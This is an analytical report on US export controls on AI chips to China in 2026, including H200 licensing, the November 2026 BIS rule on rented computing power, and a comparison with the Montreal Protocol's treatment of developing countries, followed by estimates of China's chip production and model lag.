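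The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of BIS had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Case-by-case review leaves room for that kind of pressure, and a later official could use the same discretion to slow approvals.

Few of the licensed chips arrived, because China imposed its own restrictions. Buyers needed approval for each purchase from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that more buyers were getting licenses but deliveries remained negligible. That month, according to The Information, Chinese officials told several companies they could buy limited quantities for training models.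 Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their remaining allowance in Hong Kong, which, according to Tom's Hardware, lacks the electricity to run so many chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips already counted as exported to China, but Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. If Nvidia sent all of them under the January rule, the cap implies that it had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American users.

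Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, far fewer than the number in Hong Kong, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile probably still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors.

In the same call, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

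| Measure of H200 sales to China | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Ceiling if US users had received one million | 500,000 |
| US licences, if ten companies each had the maximum | 1,000,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | 600,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large companies | 10,000 |

Deliveries were low even though Washington had licensed the chips and Chinese companies wanted them. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In 2026, Beijing's wish to reduce its dependence on American technology restricted sales of this class of hardware more than US controls did. US controls still mattered, because they kept the faster Blackwell chips off the legal market.

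The three largest buyers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, also had an alternative in Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with the export rules. They ordered more than three million of these cards, according to AsiaOne. The order had a list value of more than $35 billion, over fourteen times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter.

### Different treatment within the most restricted group

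BIS opened case-by-case review to China and Macau only. Every other country in D:5, including Russia, Iran, Iraq and North Korea, still faces a presumption of denial for the H200. The AI Diffusion Rule had put all of these countries, including China, in one tier with one policy. Since January 2026, China has had better access to American chips than the other members of D:5, a group meant for the least trusted countries.

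BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. For example, Alibaba can get case-by-case review for H200s that it will install in Hangzhou, but an application to send the same chips to an Alibaba data centre in Frankfurt starts from a presumption of denial. The notice does not explain the difference. This gave Chinese companies that needed more computing power abroad a strong reason to rent it from somebody else.

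### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Renting was lawful because the headquarters test applied only to whoever received the chips. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy them, install them in Malaysia and rent them all to a Chinese AI developer. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the permission to rent to the BIS opinion of January 2009, which covered rented computing capacity as well as software.

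The rule of 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by failing to ask. BIS reviews applications case by case.

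The threshold is low by the standards of the industry:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With Nvidia's B200 it comes to about 330 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about twelve days to repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. A Chinese start-up can still rent enough chips for small models and experiments, but a company that wants to train a leading model abroad needs a supplier with a licence.

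Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid:

- An operator must add together the computing power in linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system.
- A data centre that starts with permitted customers needs a licence if it later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, even if its owner had no part in the original export.
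- Putting the American chips inside a foreign-made server does not help. Foreign products with only a small share of American content normally fall outside the regulations, but BIS does not allow that exception here.

Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later agrees to rent 2,000 of them to Tencent. The chips stay where they are, but the new use counts as a transfer, so the operator has to apply for a licence.

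AIAIAI.FYI, a news site, overstates the rule by describing it as treating remote access itself as an export. The licence requirement applies to the chips and depends on what their holder intends to do with them. Wiley concludes that BIS has substantially narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it completely. Tying the requirement to the chips and their intended use let BIS act without waiting for Congress. Representative Michael Lawler's remote-access bill had passed the House but was not yet law, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

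The rule's terminology may also mislead readers. BIS writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" because an executive order required agencies to change the term. The rule covers ordinary AI chips and has no special category for the superhuman systems that some proposed treaties would ban.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same security threat when they use chips this way. TikTok's owner therefore does not need a licence under the data-centre control to rent a large number of chips in Singapore for ranking videos.

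The exemption avoids disrupting a large commercial business, but it is difficult to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. An operator has to know what its customer is running, and a customer that rents whole servers may not let the operator check. BIS relies on operators to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

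### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centres were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS would punish operators mainly by cutting off their future supply of chips, which may be a more serious threat than a fine to a company that must keep buying new hardware to stay competitive.

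Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, which gives operators room to dispute them. The interim final rule took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can revise it afterwards. Operators had little time to wait for a revision, and some business appears to have stopped immediately. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. This is one firm's estimate from the first weeks, and delayed contracts may still go ahead.

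The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. So the timing of a control on China can depend on the state of diplomacy and on which department has the President's support.

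### Five more countries, and a check on chip designers

BIS now requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It exempts companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

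This brings back part of the AI Diffusion Rule's approach to third countries, on a much smaller scale and without national allocations. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

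The controls also restrict Chinese firms that design their own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Under an earlier rule, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This makes it harder for a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips to order equivalent ones under its own name.

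### Whether the H200 policy survived

The November rule appears to leave the January policy in place. Neither BIS's summary of the changes nor Morrison Foerster lists any amendment to the review of H200 applications. An exporter can still apply to send H200s to Shanghai and receive case-by-case review. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping reduced the policy's value but did not change the regulations.

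Some members of Congress oppose the policy. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China, which could block these sales even if BIS wanted to allow them. Other proposals would have Commerce track chips after sale and would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

A Chinese company now faces different policies for similar computing power, depending on how and where it gets it. It faces case-by-case review if it buys H200s for use in China or rents more than 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre. The data-centre control does not apply if it rents less than that. It faces a presumption of denial if it buys H200s for its own data centre abroad, or Blackwell chips for any location.

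BIS does not publish a list of tiers, but its rules now divide countries and companies into the groups below. For the third row, the 2023 rule exempted countries that were also in the trusted columns A:5 or A:6.

| Group in practice | Examples | Policy for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries | Germany, Japan, Poland | No licence for ordinary buyers; the headquarters test and the data-centre control still apply |
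| Countries with a higher risk of diversion | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence needed, except for US-based companies and their subsidiaries |
| Other countries of concern in D:1 or D:4 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Licence needed; the 2023 rule presumed approval for most buyers without a parent in D:5 or Macau |
| China, including Hong Kong, and Macau | Alibaba in Hangzhou | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the United States under the January conditions; presumption of denial for faster chips |
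| The rest of D:5 | Russia, Iran, North Korea | Presumption of denial, including for the H200 |
| Companies from D:5 or Macau operating elsewhere | A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt | Presumption of denial for chips they buy; case-by-case review for data centres that rent them more than 12 million TPP |

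## How the ozone and climate treaties favour developing countries, and whether the tiers reverse this

The Montreal Protocol places China in a group of developing countries that get extra time, money and help with technology, whereas US export rules place it in the most restricted group. The climate treaties also count China as a developing country, although they have come to rely less on fixed groups.

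### Who gets extra time under the Montreal Protocol

The protocol controls ozone-destroying chemicals. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Countries that join, called parties, must cut their production and consumption of these chemicals by set dates. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to the ozone layer.

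The rules on extra time are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the current treaty text as the protocol's United Nations secretariat publishes it. A party qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- It is a developing country. The protocol does not define the term, so the parties agreed a list at their first meeting, and China is on it.
- Its yearly consumption of the main CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms a head when it joined, or at some later point before 1 January 1999.

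A country that qualified, known as an Article 5 party, could delay its cuts in CFCs, halons and two industrial solvents by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". It could use more of the main chemicals in the meantime, but no more than 0.3 kilograms a head. China had about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, so its ceiling was very high:

1.2 billion × 0.3 kg = 360,000 tonnes a year

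A test based on consumption per head favours populous countries. In 1997 China was the world's largest consumer and producer of ozone-depleting substances. It accounted for 30 per cent of consumption and 34 per cent of production, according to Zhao and Ortolano in *The Chinese Government’s Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003), but it still qualified as a light user because its consumption per head was low.

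When the delay ended, each Article 5 party had to measure its cuts in the main chemicals against its average consumption in 1995–1997, or against 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. A country that used more of them during the grace period therefore started its cuts from a higher level. A party that could not obtain enough of the chemicals before its own obligations began could also ask the other parties to act.

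### The fund and the promise of technology

The 1987 text included the delay but no specific promise of money or technology. The parties added both in London in 1990. In the preamble to the London Amendment, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, they acknowledged that developing countries needed "additional financial resources and access to relevant technologies".

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, developed countries pay into a Multilateral Fund on top of their other aid. The fund meets "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense that the treaty causes. For example, if a factory needs new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory's ordinary business.

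Donors and recipients share control of the fund. Each side had seven seats on the fund's executive committee for 2024, according to the *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each group.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* requires each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available safe substitutes reach Article 5 parties quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Private companies own much of this technology, and the article does not set a price or oblige any company to sell. The duty is to try, so a government could meet it even if a transfer failed.

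Article 5 then links this help to the duties. Under its fifth paragraph, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" the effective delivery of money and technology. The next two paragraphs set out what happens if the help falls short:

1. The country notifies the secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the help was inadequate.
2. The secretariat passes the notice to the other parties, who decide at their next meeting what to do.
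3. Until they decide, nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country.

This protects the country from a non-compliance case but does not cancel its duty. China made the same link in its own commitments in 1996, when, according to Zhao and Ortolano, its government said it would meet the requirements provided "sufficient funds are made available and needed technologies are transferred".

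### The ban on trade with outsiders

Countries that stayed outside the protocol got no such help. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to non-parties from January 1993. The article also provides for import bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for producing or using the chemicals. They must not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Neither restriction applies to technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals.

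Despite the trade bans, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the control measures and has submitted the data to prove it. The article also defines non-parties separately for each chemical, so a country that accepts the controls on CFCs but rejects those on a newer chemical is a non-party only for the newer one.

### Why China joined, and what it received

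China did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the national environment agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. Zhao and Ortolano, who interviewed Chinese officials, report that the ministries disagreed. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would force newly opened factories to close. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because otherwise the treaty's members would not be able to import Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs.

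The ministries agreed to stay out of the treaty until it guaranteed aid. China had a strong bargaining position because it was already the largest producer and consumer in the developing world and could expand quickly. Its delegates proposed an international fund at the first meeting of the parties, in Helsinki in 1989. India also lobbied for one, and both countries argued that developed countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. The parties created an interim fund in June 1990, and China ratified the treaty in June 1991.

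Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the dominant incentive. The timing supports this, because the trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987 but China joined only after the parties agreed to the fund. The ban probably mattered too. Imports supplied 40 per cent of the CFCs China used in 1991, and parties could not have sold it CFCs from 1993 if it had stayed out.

China soon became the fund's largest recipient. *International Environment*, a review of the protocol's operations, puts its share at almost $150 million, or 26 per cent of the total, by May 1997. In 2013 the fund committed up to $385 million more to end China's production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs, according to the research institute IISD (2013). *Barrasso Bill Ends Outdated Handouts to China*, a press release from Senator John Barrasso, a Republican critic of the arrangement, puts China's total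 at nearly $1.4 billion. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* lists about $4.49 billion in approvals for all countries from 1991 to 2025. If the two totals cover about the same period, China received roughly 31 per cent.

To qualify for the money, China had to write a national plan, set up an office to run the programme and report its figures every year. It then missed the plan's voluntary targets. In 1996 production was 94 per cent above target and consumption 65 per cent above. The government responded by giving local environment bureaus a role in enforcement. The fund also began to pay for whole industries in yearly instalments, each dependent on meeting that year's target. By the end of 1999 China had frozen its production and consumption of the main CFCs and halons, as the treaty required.

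China had until 2010 to end CFC use, while developed countries had until 1996. Article 5 provides for a gap of ten years, but the parties widened it to fourteen. They had agreed in London on a deadline of 2000 for developed countries, which put the Article 5 deadline at 2010. In 1992 they moved the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996 and left the Article 5 deadline unchanged. This gave Chinese producers a market, and China's exports of CFCs and halons, mostly to South-East Asia, increased after developed countries stopped production.

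### China's earlier dates under the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers switched from the older chemicals to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to phase down HFCs as well. They split the developing countries into two groups, with China in the earlier group and India in the later one.

| | Most developed countries | China's group | India's group |
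|---|---|---|---|
| Years of HFC use that set the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Start of freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut of 10 per cent | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final limit, as a share of the baseline | 15 per cent from 2036 | 20 per cent from 2045 | 15 per cent from 2047 |

Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported during the negotiations that China had agreed to the earlier baseline while other large users of HFCs held out for the later one. China's group must start sooner, but its final limit is looser than that of India's group.

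The Kigali dates also show how long Article 5 status can last. Each delay has an end date, but the status carries over to the next set of controls. China has had a delay for CFCs, another for HCFCs, which it must largely phase out by 2030, and a third for HFCs. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 as a poor economy with modest consumption, and will still be following a separate schedule in the 2040s.

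### How the climate treaties moved away from fixed groups

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change lists countries in two annexes. Annex I names the developed countries and the former communist economies of Europe. Annex II names the richer members of that group, which must also provide finance. China is in neither. Under a clause much like the Montreal Protocol's, how fully developing countries carry out their commitments depends on the money and technology they receive.

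The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used the lists to assign different obligations. Developed countries accepted binding emission targets for 2008–2012, and developing countries had none. China therefore had no target under Kyoto, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave it the same eventual duty as the United States with a later deadline.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign an agreement to limit its greenhouse gas emissions unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

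The Paris Agreement of 2015 stopped using the annexes to decide which countries need emission targets, and every party now sets its own. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts over time. It still requires developed countries to provide finance.

### The dispute over China's status

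In September 2022, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record under the heading *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022), declares that China "is not a developing country" and requires the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the protocol's list. Senators adopted the amendment to the resolution on China by 96 votes to 0.

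The Senate had rejected the Kyoto approach in advance, yet it later accepted a treaty that gives China until 2045 to reach its final limit. American approval may be easier to win for a delay than for an exemption. Two votes 25 years apart are weak evidence, though, because the treaties affected different industries and the Senate accompanied the second vote with a demand to end China's special status.

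The United States made its proposal at the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) records that China asked the meeting to delete the item, calling it an attempt to politicise the protocol. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau argued that a country should be reclassified only if it nominates itself. Bahrain pointed out that past decisions had followed the consumption test in Article 5. The US delegate replied that China had become one of the world's largest economies and that the parties had reclassified countries before. The countries reclassified earlier had all nominated themselves.

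No clause of the Montreal Protocol removes a country from Article 5 because its economy has grown, and the period for meeting the consumption test closed in 1999. But the parties wrote the list of developing countries, so they can change it. China would find it easy to block a change to its own status, though, because the parties habitually decide by consensus. In July 2026 they faced a possible vote over a single committee seat, which would have been the first failure of consensus in the protocol's history, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's draft report of the meeting.

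The Nairobi meeting left the proposal pending informal talks. After the 2024 meeting in Bangkok, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that opposes the arrangement, published *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties*. The paper argued that asking had not worked and supported bills to withhold American money until China's status changes. Barrasso has introduced such a bill in several Congresses. The sums at stake are growing. The parties adopted a record budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, and the estimates under discussion in July 2026 for the next three years started at $1.2 billion.

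### China's 2025 statement on special treatment in trade talks

China has shown that it will voluntarily give up some advantages of developing-country status. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new "special and differential treatment" in current or future World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations. *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, explains that such treatment includes longer periods for carrying out agreements. China has therefore said it will not seek new grace periods in WTO talks.

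WTO agreements have no legal definition of a developing country, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, and members declare their own status. China therefore did not need permission to keep the label while giving up new benefits. It also kept its rights under existing agreements.

China's position paper, quoted in *Trade* (Kanth, 2025), describes the decision as "applicable solely within the framework of the WTO" and rules out any precedent for China's treatment under other treaties. Negotiators told Kanth that the concession might not mean much, because few WTO talks were under way. The United States made a similar complaint in October, arguing that China had acted only once there was "hardly anything left to lose" (Monicken, 2025, *U.S. criticizes China’s forgoing of developing country benefits*).

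China has previously accepted less than it could have claimed. When it joined the WTO, it accepted a limit of 8.5 per cent on certain subsidies, while other developing countries had 10 per cent. It also did not claim special treatment in the talks on intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines. Together with its earlier Kigali dates, these cases suggest that China might settle for a shorter grace period than other developing countries in a new treaty, or for none. They do not suggest that it would accept another government's decision that it is no longer a developing country.

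### Treaty and tiers side by side

The AI Diffusion Rule differed from the Montreal Protocol in almost every part of its design.

| | Montreal Protocol | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The parties together | BIS alone |
| Test | Developing-country status and consumption per head | American judgements about security and diversion; for the bottom tier, mainly the US arms-embargo list |
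| What the favoured group gets | Later deadlines, money for extra costs, help with technology | Advanced chips with few or no licence requirements |
| How a country changes group | So far, only by its own request | By a change in US rules |
| How long the difference lasts | Fixed dates for each duty; no end date for the status | No end date for the tiers; allocations set only to 2027 |

The biggest practical difference is that China can block its removal from the protocol's favoured group but has no vote on its place in an American regulation. The need for consent also makes the protocol slow to adapt. The parties have not resolved the question of China's status since the United States raised it in 2023, whereas BIS could have moved Poland to the top tier with a new rule.

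The protocol's schedules are also easier to plan around than the US tiers. A Chinese refrigerator maker in 1991 knew that CFCs would stay legal until 2010, whereas the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year chip allocations within four months.

### Whether the tiers reversed the treaty

Comparing the two lists shows that the tiers reversed China's position but not the treaty's whole ordering. China is among the countries that receive the most help under the protocol, but it was among those with the least access under the tiers. A full reversal would have put the countries with Article 5 status at the bottom and the others at the top.

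| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 parties | South Korea | India, Brazil, Vietnam | China, Iran, North Korea |
| Other parties to the protocol | Germany, Japan | Poland, Portugal, Luxembourg | Russia, Belarus |

BIS based the tiers on security ties and diversion risk, not wealth. It put Russia in the bottom tier, although the protocol treats Russia as a developed country and gives it no grace period. It also gave Kenya the same default allocation as Luxembourg, a much richer country. The tiers do overlap somewhat with wealth, since 16 of the 18 foreign countries in the top tier are developed countries under the protocol and most countries in the bottom tier are developing ones.

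The claim that the tiers reverse the treaties is more convincing for technology. Article 10A commits governments to help China obtain advanced technology on favourable terms, while export licence applications for bottom-tier countries faced a presumption of denial, which still applies to China for the fastest chips. The comparison is inexact because Article 10A covers safe substitutes for a harmful product, whereas AI chips are general-purpose hardware that can serve both harmful and harmless projects.

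The tiers did not reverse the treaty's lighter duties, because the tiers bound exporters and not the Chinese state. To reverse those duties, the AI Diffusion Rule would have had to set stricter safety limits for China than for the United States, and it set no such limits. A Chinese developer that obtained enough chips from domestic factories could have trained a model of any size without breaching the tiers.

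The protocol also has restrictions that resemble export controls. Article 4 barred members from selling the main chemicals to non-members and discouraged them from supplying the technology to make those chemicals. China did not join until 1991. The bottom tier resembled these restrictions, which the treaty's defenders mention less often than the fund.

Article 4 of the protocol, however, gave governments a reason to change their policy on ozone-depleting chemicals. China escaped the trade ban by ratifying the protocol, and even a country that refused to join could have regained normal trade by showing that it met the same limits. The tiers gave Beijing no comparable reason to change its AI policy, because China's place in the bottom tier depended on the 1989 arms embargo.

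## How far the controls have held China back

The Montreal Protocol gave China extra time because Chinese factories could not yet replace the chemicals they used. If China asked for extra time under an AI treaty, it could point to a shortage of computing power. But the United States, which would have to agree to the delay, has tried to cause that shortage through export controls since 2022. By late 2026 China was far behind in AI chips, but its best models were only a few months behind the best American ones.

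### Shares of the world's AI computing power

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Geopolitics of AI*, which it published in October 2026, reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The shares are based on customs records and an estimate of what China makes itself.

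An older estimate of China's share was higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a list of about 500 systems compiled from company announcements, rankings and other public sources. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China had 15 per cent. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the fall from 15 to 10 per cent may be due to the change of method. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that such figures for China are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

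Chinese sources sometimes give a much higher share. According to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in September that China had 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. His figures cover computing capacity in general, so they are not comparable with counts of AI chips.

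Smuggled chips are one reason that counts may fall short. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI puts this at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and its other figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. China's share of the world's stock at that date can then be worked out with and without the smuggled chips:

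660,000 ÷ 3% = 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide

1.2 million ÷ 22 million ≈ 5.5% without smuggled chips

1.86 million ÷ 22 million ≈ 8.5% with them

A count that missed every smuggled chip would therefore leave out about a third of China's stock. Customs data probably include some of them, since selling these chips is legal inside China and importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials.

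Rented chips are harder to assign to a country. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and Pilz and colleagues counted systems by location. If a Beijing company rents a data centre in Malaysia, neither method counts that computing power as China's.

### What China can make itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In an analysis updated in September 2026, Epoch AI compared its output with Nvidia's.

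| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power, because each chip is much weaker. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share is only 6 per cent. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend at 4-bit arithmetic.

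Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A system that large can suit models whose work divides into many small pieces, but traffic between distant chips may slow it down. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge its performance.

Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has controlled since December 2024. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much depends on foreign supply:

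| Memory used | Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower conventional memory, which Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China itself supplies in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise that share to about 11 per cent. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's probable output in 2026.

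Satellite images give a separate check on these production figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images of buildings and cooling towers, together with company disclosures, to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts this at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. By that comparison, Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

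Domestic AI chips passed half of the Chinese market in 2026, with Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon gaining alongside Huawei, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

### The chips China bought legally

Chinese developers also had years of legal purchases to draw on. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips. Nvidia designed both chips to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese developer could do without American hardware.

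Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement. Chips last for several years, so controls reduce a country's computing power gradually, as its old stock becomes obsolete and rivals install newer hardware. The memory stockpile delayed the effect further. The controls may therefore affect Chinese developers more in 2027 than they did in 2025.

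### How far behind the models are

The best-measured leading Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much later models with public weights reached the same scores as closed models. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind closed models, while Amazon's Ergo, an American model with public weights, was 177 days behind.

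Kimi was even closer on its launch day. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot built it by further training Kimi K3, its July model. The company therefore improved its position within three months without training a new base model.

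Other estimates are similar. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, wrote that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from more than a year to about four months. He added that Chinese models then went quiet for two months while American companies released a series of flagship models, and many Chinese readers thought the gap had widened again. Estimates of the lag in months depend heavily on which company released a model most recently.

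Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and that the company said it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This claim is weaker evidence than Kimi's results because Alibaba was assessing its own product.

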